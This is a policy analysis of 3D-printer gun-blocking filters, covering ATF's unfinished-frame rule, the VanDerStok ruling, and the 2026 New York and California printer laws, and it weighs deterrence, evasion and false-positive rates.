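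Supporters of gun filters make a similar argument, whether or not they mention banknotes. Farrar writes in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that they are betting the inconvenience will discourage most would-be gunmakers. Everytown, the gun-control group sponsoring California's printer bill, points to teenagers who might be tempted to print a weapon at home, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). The bill would not require a perfect detection rate.

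The strength of this argument depends on three quantities. Let c be the share of would-be gunmakers who submit files without disguising them, r the share of those people whom the filter stops, and d the share of those stopped who then obtain a gun another way. The filter prevents a share

c × r × (1 − d)

of the would-be gunmakers from getting a gun. If c is 60%, r is 90% and d is 50%, the share is 27%. These numbers are invented, and no reliable estimates of c or d seem to exist. Detector tests measure only r, so even a perfect score says little about how many guns a filter would prevent.

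A casual counterfeiter usually starts with a genuine note, which already carries the issuer's mark, whereas a casual gunmaker starts with a file from the internet, which a more skilled person may already have altered. One expert can therefore help many unskilled users, and c could fall over time. The filter's operators could add popular altered files to the library, but other people might already have used those files by the time the operators found them.

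Some of the people in Everytown's examples do not look like casual users. Police found 27 finished or nearly finished guns and two printers in the bedroom of a San Jose teenager, and investigators found 35 machine-gun conversion devices in the home of a man in Santa Clara County. People who make guns in such numbers have a strong reason to get around a filter. But a filter might have discouraged some of them at the first attempt, before they had put time and money into making guns.

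A counterfeit note that gets through usually costs whoever accepts it the note's face value, whereas a gun can kill. This greater harm strengthens the case for preventing even a modest share of guns, but it also makes each miss much more serious. The banknote precedent can't determine how many brackets or prosthetics it would be reasonable to block to achieve that reduction.

### Evidence of an effect on counterfeiting

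The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group says that its technology deters counterfeiting and that overall levels remain low, but it gives no figures for the effect of the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS). No public study seems to have measured this effect. Counterfeiting could also be low because of holograms, special paper or careful shopkeepers.

Early accounts were discouraging. Murdoch wrote in 2006 that small-scale counterfeiting operations had increased as home equipment improved. The increase might have been larger without the CDS, so it does not show that the system failed. The E-Sylum's *Cyber Counterfeit Detector* (2004) quotes a Wired article that called Photoshop's check "little more than a speed bump", though Adobe insisted it was right to include it. The article assessed how easily users could get past the check, not how many people it deterred.

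Central banks could compare counterfeits of marked and unmarked designs that circulate at the same time, counting only those made on home printers. This comparison could still overstate the mark's effect, because newer notes usually have other improved security features and counterfeiters might switch to older designs.

A count of blocked attempts would also help, but the group says the CDS does not track how people use their computers. This protects users' privacy and presumably means central banks have no such count. Gun filters could report every blocked job, but that would raise the same privacy problem as keeping a record of past print jobs.

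## Unfinished gun frames and the law's own test of shape

American law defines gun parts in words, and officials apply the definition to objects. The law relies on words because nobody has the power to settle what counts as a gun part by making one, as a central bank does by printing its banknotes. Much like a detector, the definition divides objects into two groups, and sellers who know roughly where the threshold lies have designed products to fall just below it.

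The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires gun makers and dealers to hold a federal licence, check buyers' backgrounds, keep sales records and mark firearms with serial numbers. The Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a firearm in full. One of its several branches covers any weapon that fires, is designed to fire, or "may readily be converted" to do so. Another covers the frame or receiver of such a weapon, the part that houses the firing mechanism. A 1938 law had covered every part of a gun, but the 1968 Act did not regulate sellers of triggers and barrels. A company selling guns in pieces therefore had to worry only about the frame or receiver.

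### Parts just short of the line

For years the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) classified unfinished frames and receivers, known as blanks, by their form. In a 2004 letter it said it assessed how complete a sample was and compared it with a finished gun of the same type. It once classed a frame as a firearm despite extra "material left on top", so a part with a sprue attached could still count as a firearm. But in January 2021 ATF told a federal court that an unfinished frame was not a firearm merely because someone could readily convert it into one.

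Companies sold unfinished receivers that they considered just too incomplete to count as firearms under the Gun Control Act. They called them "80 percent" receivers, though the Act contains no percentage. Buyers needed no background check and got a part with no serial number, which they then finished at home.

The incentive is easy to write down. Let c(x) be the completeness of a blank x and w(x) the work that the buyer still has to do. If the law covers x when c(x) ≥ t, the seller's best product is the one that solves

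minimise w(x), subject to c(x) < t.

This is the minimum cost camouflage that Dalvi and colleagues described for spam, except that the buyer does the work. A test of form does not keep w(x) high. Suppose a law regulated wall brackets and inspectors judged them by how many of their features were present. A seller would leave out the screw holes, which take two minutes to drill, and keep the arm, which might take a day to make. Inspectors could respond by lowering the threshold t, but this would produce more false positives.

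Police forces sent ATF about 1,600 "ghost guns" (privately made guns without serial numbers) for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. Some of this twelvefold rise may reflect growing police attention, since the count includes only guns submitted for tracing. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) gives a wider ATF count of about 45,240 suspected privately made firearms from potential crime scenes between 2016 and 2021. Neither count shows how many of the guns began as blanks.

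Both counts also stop before ATF changed its test in 2022, so they cannot show whether the change worked. Later totals would be hard to interpret too, because a blank sold in 2020 can turn up as a finished gun years later, and someone who can no longer buy an unmarked blank may print a whole frame instead.

### From completeness to effort

ATF's *Definition of "Frame or Receiver" and Identification of Firearms* (2022) treats a partially complete frame or receiver as a firearm if it is designed to function as one after completion, or if someone can "readily" complete it. TechSpot lists eight factors for deciding what "readily" means: time, ease, expertise, equipment, expense, the availability of other parts, scope and feasibility. ATF may also weigh other factors. It can now consider templates, tools, instructions and marketing materials that the seller supplies with the part. Previously,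 it examined only the part.

The rule still depends on shape for the least finished parts. It applies only once a part is "clearly identifiable" as an unfinished component of a weapon, and it excludes raw castings, unmachined bodies and similar articles. A second provision covers kits of parts that a buyer can readily assemble into a gun. It addresses the division of a gun into parts by treating the contents of one box as one object, which a printer filter can't do.

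In the notation above, a simplified version of the new test covers a blank x when w(x) ≤ τ, where τ is the most work that still counts as "readily". Any blank outside the rule takes more than τ to finish, so the regulator directly sets the minimum work an evader must do. Sellers can still design blanks that fall just outside the rule, but these can no longer be quickly made into guns.

The weakness of this version is that the work, w(x), depends on more than x. A machinist finishes a bracket faster than a novice, and a good template helps both. The work also shrinks as home tools improve, so a blank could become a firearm under the law without changing shape.

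### *Bondi v. VanDerStok*

Gun companies and hobbyists challenged the rule before ATF could enforce it. They argued that the Act covered no parts kits or unfinished frames, however close to completion. A district court and the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals agreed. The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two on 26 March 2025, in an opinion by Justice Neil Gorsuch.

Gorsuch began with ordinary language. Words for manufactured things, which linguists call artifact nouns, usually describe a function, and people often use them before the thing is finished. A writer calls an incomplete manuscript her novel, and someone who buys a flat-pack table calls it a table. A disassembled rifle is still a weapon. Gorsuch thought Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contained everything needed to build a pistol, was a weapon too.

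He then took a standard from the Act itself, which lists starter guns as weapons. These guns fire blanks at sporting events, but an ordinary person can convert one to fire bullets in less than an hour with everyday tools. Work of that length and difficulty must therefore count as converting a gun readily. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the Polymer80 kit made a gun from it in 21 minutes. One trial by one person is weak evidence of how long a typical buyer would take, but that buyer could take more than twice as long and still finish within the hour.

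For frames sold alone, the majority relied on three further points:

- The Act requires a serial number on the frame of every firearm, including some firearms whose frames are unfinished, so "frame" must sometimes include an unfinished one.
- ATF had for decades covered some unfinished frames, including ones no more complete than Polymer80's.
- The challengers said they had no "quarrel" with that earlier practice, which undercut their claim that the Act reached only finished frames.

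Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, pointed out that Congress wrote "readily be converted" into the provision on weapons and left it out of the provision on frames. He took the omission as deliberate and argued that an object someone must still convert into a frame is not yet a frame. He also feared that the majority's logic would turn ordinary AR-15 rifles into illegal machine guns, because owners can convert them. Gorsuch replied that a different statute governs machine guns and that the government did not claim the power to treat the rifles that way. The wording supports Thomas, but his reading would let a seller avoid the frame provision by leaving one easy step undone.

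Both dissenters also disputed the majority's method. The majority treated the case as a facial challenge, an attack on the two provisions as a whole instead of on their application to a particular product. On this approach, the challengers lose if the Act covers even one kit and one unfinished frame that the provisions cover, and Polymer80's products were enough. The Court did not have to ask how many objects fall under the provisions but not the Act, which are the rule's false positives. Thomas objected that a regulation defining "motorcycle" as any motor vehicle would pass the same test, since some motor vehicles are motorcycles. Justice Samuel Alito questioned whether this standard suited challenges to regulations, and suggested asking the parties for further briefs on it.

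Gorsuch acknowledged the limits of the decision with the puzzle of the heap. If someone removes grains of sand one at a time, at some point the heap is gone. Likewise, a few lines of prose are not yet a novel, and a pile of logs is not yet a table. The Court did not say when a blank is too unfinished to count as a frame, whether the rule lawfully covers any particular product beyond its examples, or how much weight ATF may give to tools and instructions.

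### One shape, two answers

The question about tools and instructions matters most for automatic filters. Thomas reproduced two photographs from an ATF letter to gun dealers. Both show receivers that need the same work to finish, but one has a jig (a guide for positioning tools) and drill bits beside it. According to Thomas, the rule treats the receiver with the tools as a firearm and leaves the other unregulated.

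He meant this as a criticism of the rule, but it also shows that a detector working from shape alone cannot reproduce the rule's results. Such a detector would give both receivers the same score, so it would misclassify one of them at any threshold, no matter how much data its developers had.

Most of what ATF weighs is missing from a design file.

| What ATF weighs | What a design file contains |
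|---|---|
| How much of the part still has to change | Often enough for an estimate, if the program has the finished design |
| Time and ease | Some clues, but the answer depends on the person and the tools |
| Expertise and equipment | Nothing about the user's skill or workshop |
| Expense and availability of other parts | Nothing about prices or suppliers |
| Templates, tools and instructions | Nothing, unless the user submits them too |
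| Marketing | At most a name or description, which the user can change |

The functional check that the Columbia team suggested might improve the estimates in the first two rows, but it would still need information about the user.

ATF can get more of these facts because it deals with businesses. A company has to tell customers what its product is for, and the name "Buy Build Shoot" left little doubt about the purpose. Advertisers on Tieba were similarly constrained because they had to keep their contact details readable. Someone printing a part at home doesn't need to advertise it. ATF also has time to examine a sample, while a slicer has to check a file quickly because the user is waiting.

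The 2022 federal rule largely doesn't cover home printing. According to TechSpot, ATF says people may make detectable firearms for their own use, with a 3D printer or other tools, and generally don't need to put serial numbers on them unless they run a gun-making business. The state printer laws are therefore meant to control an activity the federal rule mostly doesn't, and their filters have less information to work with.

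### The charge of vagueness

A test with many factors and no fixed limit is hard to follow. On 17 August 2026, as the same litigation continued, Reed O'Connor, the chief federal district judge in northern Texas, ruled for Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. He found the provisions on kits and unfinished frames unconstitutionally vague because they left people to guess when a piece of metal or plastic became a firearm and gave ATF too much discretion. He separately held that they violated the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms. The challengers lost their remaining administrative-law claims, according to The Western Journal's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era 'Frame and Receiver Rule' Violates Second Amendment*.

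The Supreme Court had considered only whether the Act gave ATF the authority to regulate such products, so O'Connor could decide the constitutional questions. His injunction protects Defense Distributed and the foundation's current and future members. It does not remove the whole rule nationwide, as Josh C notes in *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era 'Ghost Gun' Rule Unconstitutional*.

When the Justice Department issued the rule, it replied to objections of vagueness that courts had rejected many such challenges to the word "readily", and that it had added the exclusion for raw castings and similar articles to remove doubt (Federal Register, 2022). The exclusion helps only with objects that nobody would mistake for a frame. In a later brief, Defense Distributed (2025) called the "clearly identifiable" provision a second source of vagueness.

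Two justices in the majority had also addressed the problem. Sonia Sotomayor wrote that a manufacturer in doubt could ask ATF to classify its product. Critics quoted in the Federal Register had already objected that ATF's classification letters are not binding or public. Brett Kavanaugh accepted that the line was "not entirely clear", but noted that the government can punish licensing, record-keeping and serial-number violations only if the person knew the conduct was unlawful. He was more concerned about background checks, where the law sets a lower standard.

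The older test was not very precise either. A seller could not tell from the 2004 letter how complete a blank could be before it counted as a firearm, and had to send in a sample to be sure. The objection that the newer test is imprecise is strongest for blanks that take several hours to finish or need unusual tools, and weak for the Polymer80 kit.

A published time limit would solve much of the problem. Regulators often have reason to avoid exact limits because sellers design to them, but this matters less when the limit measures effort. If the limit were one hour, a blank that took 61 minutes to finish would be legal but would still require about as much work as the regulator wanted. ATF would have to specify the trial, for example as the median time for ten inexperienced people using a standard set of tools. This would be slower than comparing two pieces of metal, and sellers would dispute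 the choice of people and tools, but they would at least know what the standard was.

The rule has remained in place through one change of government so far. In April 2026 a Justice Department lawyer wrote that the department would keep the definition of "frame" and "receiver" after a review ordered by President Trump, according to The Western Journal's *Trump DOJ Keeps Biden-Era Gun Rule*. The same review produced 34 notices of final and proposed gun rules. Tuccille (2026) describes them in *ATF Rule Changes Could Ease Restrictions for Gun Owners and Dealers* as a modest loosening overall.

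California and the Giffords Law Center, a gun-control group, sued because they thought the rule's definitions did not go far enough, and won in part. A federal appeals court threw out that victory on 21 August 2026 because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, according to *9th Circ. Tosses Calif. Ghost Gun Suit Over Standing* (Clough, 2026).

Judging parts by function can also help their sellers. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gun-Rights Group Asks Judge To Stick With Ruling That Tossed 'Ghost Gun' Ban* reports that Judge Maryellen Noreika struck down Delaware's ban on incomplete frames and receivers in September. She reasoned that unfinished frames are "not functionally different from firearms" and therefore have the same constitutional protection. Delaware has asked her to reconsider, arguing that requiring serial numbers is at most a small burden on gun owners.

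## The New York and California printer laws of 2026

Federal law mostly lets people make guns at home for their own use, so New York and California have turned to regulating 3D printers. In 2026 each state enacted a ban on selling printers that lack a gun filter. Neither ban is in force yet. Both depend on a finding that such filters are feasible, and may never take effect without one.

### New York: an expert group decides first

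New York put its measure in the state budget. Both houses passed it on 21 May 2026, and it became law on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The ban itself is short. Under the section printed in the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), nobody may sell or deliver a 3D printer in the state unless it has blocking technology. A companion section, in the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), sets out what has to happen first:

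1. Within 90 days of the section taking effect, three state bodies convene a working group of experts in 3D printing, artificial intelligence, digital security, gun regulation and public safety.
2. Within a year of convening, the group recommends minimum standards for blocking technology.
3. Within nine months of receiving the recommendations, the state's criminal justice agency issues rules.
4. One year after the rules, the sales ban begins.

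These periods add up to three years. ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026) reported on 10 June that the law would take effect the following week. If the working group's period also began on that date, the ban will begin by around June 2029, unless someone misses a deadline.

The working group can also halt the process by reporting that blocking is not technologically feasible. The state then doesn't have to write any rules until the group decides otherwise, and without rules the ban has no start date. The section does not define "feasible", and a group could reasonably reach either conclusion from the Columbia results. It might expect a filter to recognise listed parts only after simple changes to their files, or also after someone has divided the parts or built them up with extra material.

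Once the ban is in force, the attorney general can seek court orders and restitution, and anyone damaged by a violation can sue. The civil penalty of $5,000 per product applies only to a "gun industry member", which might not include an ordinary electronics shop. The only exemption from the filter is for buyers who hold both a state gunsmith's licence and a federal firearms licence, so it doesn't cover a hospital that prints prosthetics. The attorney general must authorise each exempt purchase.

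### California: a standard that someone else has to write

California's Assembly Bill 2047, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, passed its final vote on 31 August by 60 to 18 (LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026) lists every vote and amendment). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 26 September with nine other gun bills, as the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026) announced. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), gives the first move to ASTM International, a private organisation whose committees write voluntary technical standards:

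1. From 1 July 2027 at the latest, the California Department of Justice checks every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for gun-blocking technology on 3D printers.
2. If ASTM has, the department decides whether the standard demonstrates that blocking is feasible.
3. If it does, the department has up to 24 months to publish minimum performance standards.
4. One year after that, selling a printer without a compliant filter becomes unlawful.

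If ASTM has not published a standard by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking. The ban would take effect by mid-2030 at the latest if the department finds a standard in July 2027, and by mid-2032 if it finds one in July 2029.

An ASTM standard may not give the department evidence that detection is feasible, because ASTM could publish a method for measuring a detector's error rates without showing that any detector meets a useful target. Printer makers can take part in ASTM's work, and those that oppose the law have a reason not to hurry.

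Once ASTM has acted, the department may add requirements that the ASTM standard lacks. It may also borrow from another state's rules, so New York's rules could shape California's.

Before the August amendments, the bill required the department to produce a standard itself and set fixed deadlines for manufacturers, as Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* explains. The amendments also removed most of the enforcement provisions. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the June version allowed civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and made it a misdemeanour to disable a filter to make guns. The final text makes non-compliant sales unlawful but sets no penalty, and it no longer mentions disabling a filter.

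The bill also lost some of its exemptions. The June version excluded printers sold only to aerospace, biomedical, automotive and engineering companies. The final text excludes only printers used exclusively to make props for the entertainment industry, though the department can add other exceptions.

Selling a used 3D printer without a filter would apparently become unlawful in California. The ban will cover any "transfer for consideration", and the final text lacks the June version's exemption for private resale of older machines. The exemption for existing machines reported in TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* does apply to people who keep their printers.

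As of early October 2026, ASTM had not published the standard that California's law depends on. New York's working group should have convened by about mid-September, if its deadline ran from mid-June. TechRadar reports that Colorado and Washington are pursuing comparable measures but have not enacted equivalent requirements. Neither legislature normally meets in the autumn, so further progress will probably have to wait until 2027. In May, Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* identified a ban on circumvention as the main difference between California's bill and the Colorado and Washington proposals, but California has since dropped the ban.

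### How the demand on evasion changed

AB 2047 began with a strict requirement for resistance to evasion and ended with none of its own.

| Version | What the filter had to withstand | Who would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced, 17 February | Evasion by "a technically skilled user" | State regulators, before certifying it |
| Amended, 15 June | "Foreseeable circumvention attempts", whose likelihood it had to reduce substantially | Developers and manufacturers |
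| Signed, 26 September | Not specified | Not specified |

The February wording, which the Assembly Committee on Public Safety summarised in March, describes something close to an adaptive attack, because a technically skilled user can study the filter and design a change to defeat it. The June version covered foreseeable attempts, which can be listed before testing starts. It also limited the test to "identified design files", so both the guns and the disguises could be known in advance, roughly as in Columbia's benchmark. A detector that passed such a test might still fail the February requirement.

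Both versions placed this demand on the "software controls process", the part of the system that sends each file to the detector and stops the job if the detector flags it. The clause might therefore, on a narrow reading, have covered only users who bypass the check. A separate clause covered altered shapes more directly, requiring detectors to recognise gun files commonly shared online "and modified versions of those files" with a high degree of accuracy. It did not list the modifications. A rotated copy of a file is plainly a modified version, but it is arguable whether half a file counts as one.

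Neither version required perfect results, and New York never required as much as California's February bill. The New York working group only has to recommend safeguards that "reduce the risk of circumvention".

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wrote that, with the June change, the bill "simply drops the pretense that this mandate is expected to work". That was too strong a criticism of the June text, which still required an "acceptably low level of evasion". The change also made the requirement easier to test. No published gun detector has been shown to stop a skilled evader, but a legislature that mainly wants to discourage casual users doesn't need one that can. EFF's criticism fits the final text better, because how well a filter resists evasion now depends entirely on what ASTM and the department choose to require.

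The change in who does the testing may matter as much as the law's wording, because developers who test their own defences have a poor record in research on adversarial examples. The February bill required developers to give the state access to their detectors, technical explanations, and the list of gun files used to build them. By 18 May, the bill had dropped state certification and relied on manufacturers' own statements, according to the Assembly's third-reading analysis. The final law permits self-certification but doesn't require it.

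### What a printer would have to recognise

New York's law requires a detector to determine whether a file "can be used to program" a printer to make a firearm or an illegal part, which would include designs that are on no list. That is broader than Farrar's description of the law, in which software compares each design with a database of known gun parts. Columbia's test provides no evidence on whether a detector can identify unlisted designs, because every prohibited item in it was a version of a catalogued design.

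New York's "illegal firearm parts" include unfinished frames and receivers, as well as any "major component of a firearm". The ordinary meaning of that phrase could cover a barrel, which is a tube. To identify an unfinished frame, the printer would have to rely on the file alone, while ATF also considers the seller's tools, instructions and marketing.

California's final law covers only firearms, as the state's Penal Code defines them, and devices that convert semi-automatic weapons into machine guns. Columbia tested such conversion devices, so the published evidence fits California's law better than New York's. California defines such a device as "a part or combination of parts", so the definition includes a device made in two pieces, although a filter that checks one file at a time may never receive both pieces together.

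New York also counts any machine that cuts material under the control of a design file as a 3D printer. This creates a new problem for shape detection, because the instructions for a cutting machine describe the tool's movements but need not describe the piece being cut. The same four drilled holes could finish a wall bracket or a door hinge, and a filter may be unable to tell which from the file. California's definition covers only machines that build objects in layers from "a resin or similar material", which leaves out cutting machines and may leave out some metal printers.

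Both laws define blocking technology as letting a job proceed only after the detector has determined that the file would not produce a prohibited item. A file that crashes the detector, or that arrives when a remote detector is offline, should therefore not print. This would stop the simplest evasions, but a faulty detector or a lost internet connection would also stop lawful jobs.

The June version of AB 2047 described two main ways to build the check into a printer. A "firmware design" would run the detector on the printer's own movement instructions. An "integrated pre-print software design" would limit the printer to jobs from one slicer or similar program, which would check the 3D model before converting it. The second gives the detector a more complete shape to examine, but it prevents owners from choosing their own software. The final law contains no preference for either design.

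Both states have tried to make gun files available for research. New York may build a library of gun designs, including scans of seized firearms, and share it under safeguards with printer makers, software developers and other experts. California exempts people who distribute gun files solely to develop or test blocking technology from one of its civil liability laws. These provisions could make independent tests like Columbia's easier to run. But scans would be less useful than design files, because a scan of an assembled gun mainly shows its outside.

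### Filters already on offer

Everytown for Gun Safety, which sponsored AB 2047, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that "the technology already exists" to identify and block print jobs for guns. Thingiverse, a design-sharing website, has already adopted automated screening for gun files. The Spanish company Print&Go markets a program to block gun printing, and 3DPrinterOS, which makes software for managing printers, has worked with Montclair State University in New Jersey on recognising gun parts.

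None of the three seems to have a published test that gives its false-positive and false-negative rates. They may work well, but the public has only their makers' claims. They also control different things. Thingiverse can keep a file off its own site, but it can't stop anyone from printing a copy from elsewhere. Printer-management software can be more effective in a university workshop, where staff control the machines, than in a home, where the owner can replace the software.

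A useful published test would measure false-positive and false-negative rates on the same set of files, including lawful lookalikes, with separate results for each kind of alteration.

### A million print jobs a day

Suppose that people in a large market send 1,000,000 jobs to their printers each day and that 10 of them are prohibited. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured either. If a share *f* of lawful jobs triggers a false alarm and the filter catches a share *r* of the prohibited ones, then

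share of alarms that are correct = 10*r* / (10*r* + 999,990*f*).

The table shows the best case, in which the filter catches all ten. Columbia's team aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.01%, but its test on 1,000 permitted files is consistent with a rate as high as about 0.3%.

| False-positive rate | Lawful jobs blocked each day | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | About 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 9% |
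| 0.001% | About 10 | 50% |

Even if a detector met the Columbia team's goal, ten of every eleven jobs it blocked would be lawful. If half of the prohibited jobs were disguised well enough to get through, only about one in 21 blocked jobs would be prohibited. For half of all blocked jobs to be prohibited, the false-positive rate would have to be near 0.001%. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, a developer would have to test about 300,000 permitted files without a single false alarm.

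These figures look less alarming for an individual owner. Someone who prints one object a day would get a false alarm about once in 27 years at a rate of 0.01%, and about once in 11 months at 0.3%. A business that prints 1,000 different objects a day would have about three jobs wrongly blocked each day at the higher rate. False alarms also won't be spread evenly, because a filter that mistakes a particular hinge for a gun part will probably do so every time. A company that sells that hinge then couldn't print it at all.

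Someone would also have to deal with complaints about blocked jobs. If checking each job takes five minutes, 100 jobs a day would take one person about eight hours, and 3,000 would take about 31 full-time workers. Neither law requires manufacturers to offer an appeal.

The May and June versions of AB 2047 would have required the state to set acceptable false-positive and false-negative rates. The final text leaves both rates to the performance standards, as New York's law does. Whether blocking is "feasible" may depend largely on who sets these rates.

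### The case for a filter

Everytown's main argument is that existing laws act too late. Police often learn of an untraceable gun only after a crime, whereas a filter that worked correctly would stop the gun before anyone made it. According to the Senate Committee on Public Safety, California already allows only licensed manufacturers to make guns with a 3D printer. Such a filter would therefore take no lawful option away from most printer owners in the state.

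Like banknote detection, the filter is aimed mainly at casual users. A teenager too young to buy a pistol would need technical knowledge to get around it, and might give up. Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg told ABC7 New York that the measure "could be a complete game changer".

Supporters can also answer the objection that the technology doesn't work, because under the laws printer makers won't have to install blocking if experts find that it isn't feasible. The final version of AB 2047 has support from the California Police Chiefs Association, the California Medical Association and the city of Los Angeles, according to Everytown for Gun Safety.

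There is strong evidence that home-made guns are a growing problem, but the share made on 3D printers is uncertain. Police submitted nearly 27,500 privately made guns from crimes to federal authorities in 2023, up from about 1,600 in 2017, according to an Associated Press report carried by Netscape News. The federal count does not separate printed guns from other privately made guns. Bauer-Kahan cites an Everytown report that recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024, but without the underlying counts, this could mean a rise from 10 guns to 110 or from 1,000 to 11,000.

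Her statement also describes a raid in Santa Rosa, where police seized three printers and 167 firearms, 150 of which had obliterated serial numbers. Those 150 guns once had serial numbers, so most of them probably came from a factory rather than the printers. The case shows that an illegal gun business owned printers, but it is weak evidence of how many guns a filter would have prevented.

### The case against one

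Critics' first objection is that people can get around a filter. Weinberg expects people to alter designs or replace the software on their printers. EFF (2026) adds that a determined gunmaker can build a printer from widely available equipment. The California Rifle & Pistol Association expects criminals to buy machines in other states. If so, a filter might mainly inconvenience people who never intended to print a gun.

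These objections vary in strength. TechRadar suggests that someone could defeat database matching by changing a design's dimensions or dividing it into parts. Columbia's geometric signature is unaffected by uniform resizing, so changing the dimensions may not fool a good detector. No published gun-detection test has covered designs divided into parts. Better detection can't help once an owner has replaced the software. California's decision not to punish circumvention strengthens this objection, although the state's existing ban on unlicensed gun printing still applies.

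False blocks are the second concern. The Senate Committee on Public Safety listed drone and aerospace companies among the opponents of the June version, alongside printer sellers such as MatterHackers. Those companies print brackets and housings as part of their business. The final law left out the exemption that might have protected some of them.

Schneier's warning about surveillance applies however accurate the filter is. A detector needs regular updates to recognise new designs, and a detector on a remote server needs a copy of every file. Some of those files will be unreleased products, medical devices or private projects. Neither state's printer law requires the check to run on the owner's machine, or sets limits on how long a company may keep the files or on its reports to the police. The New York working group and the California department could add such protections, but the laws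 don't require them to.

EFF also objects to the effect on open-source software. The June version allowed designs compatible with open-source printers, but only if they were as hard to circumvent as closed designs. That is difficult when users have the right and the ability to change the code. A volunteer who writes printer software may be unable to afford to test a detector or to stop others from removing it.

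An unusual range of groups opposed the June version, including the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, Gun Owners of California, ACLU California Action, the Free Software Foundation and the repair company iFixit. The gun groups object partly because they oppose further gun regulation. The digital rights and repair groups could support strict gun laws and still object to a printer that won't carry out its owner's instructions.

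Courts may have to settle some of the constitutional questions. Judiciary Committee staff thought the June bill was unlikely to violate the Second Amendment, because it regulated sales of machines and not guns themselves. They were less sure about the First Amendment, since the state would compel companies to install particular software and courts have disagreed about when code counts as speech. A federal appeals court held in 2026 that people who distribute printable gun files must show that the code has an expressive purpose before the First Amendment protects it. That reasoning probably helps the states, because code that blocks printing mainly serves to control a machine.

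### Disagreements of fact and of aim

Researchers could measure some of the facts in dispute. Supporters believe that many would-be gunmakers use popular files without altering them, while critics expect altered files to spread quickly. A study of the designs used to print guns that police have seized could test this, at least for people who got caught. Researchers could measure false blocks by running a detector on a large sample of real print jobs, with the owners' consent and without stopping any jobs. They could also measure how often owners replace their printers' software now, though a filter might give more of them a reason to do it.

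Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same measurements. Suppose a filter prevented a quarter of home-printed guns and wrongly blocked 100 jobs a day. Everytown might well call this a success, since it has never asked for a perfect filter. EFF could accept both figures and still object that a general-purpose tool should not inspect its owner's work. Supporters give more weight than critics to the people who would otherwise be shot, while critics are more concerned that a system built to block gun files could later block designs that infringe a patent or offend a government.

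Better test results may therefore do little to change the main campaigners' positions. EFF says that no amendment could make the mandate work, and Everytown backed both the June version, which included requirements on evasion, and the final version, which has none. The results matter more to New York's working group and California's Department of Justice, which have to decide whether blocking is feasible and, if so, how many errors to allow.
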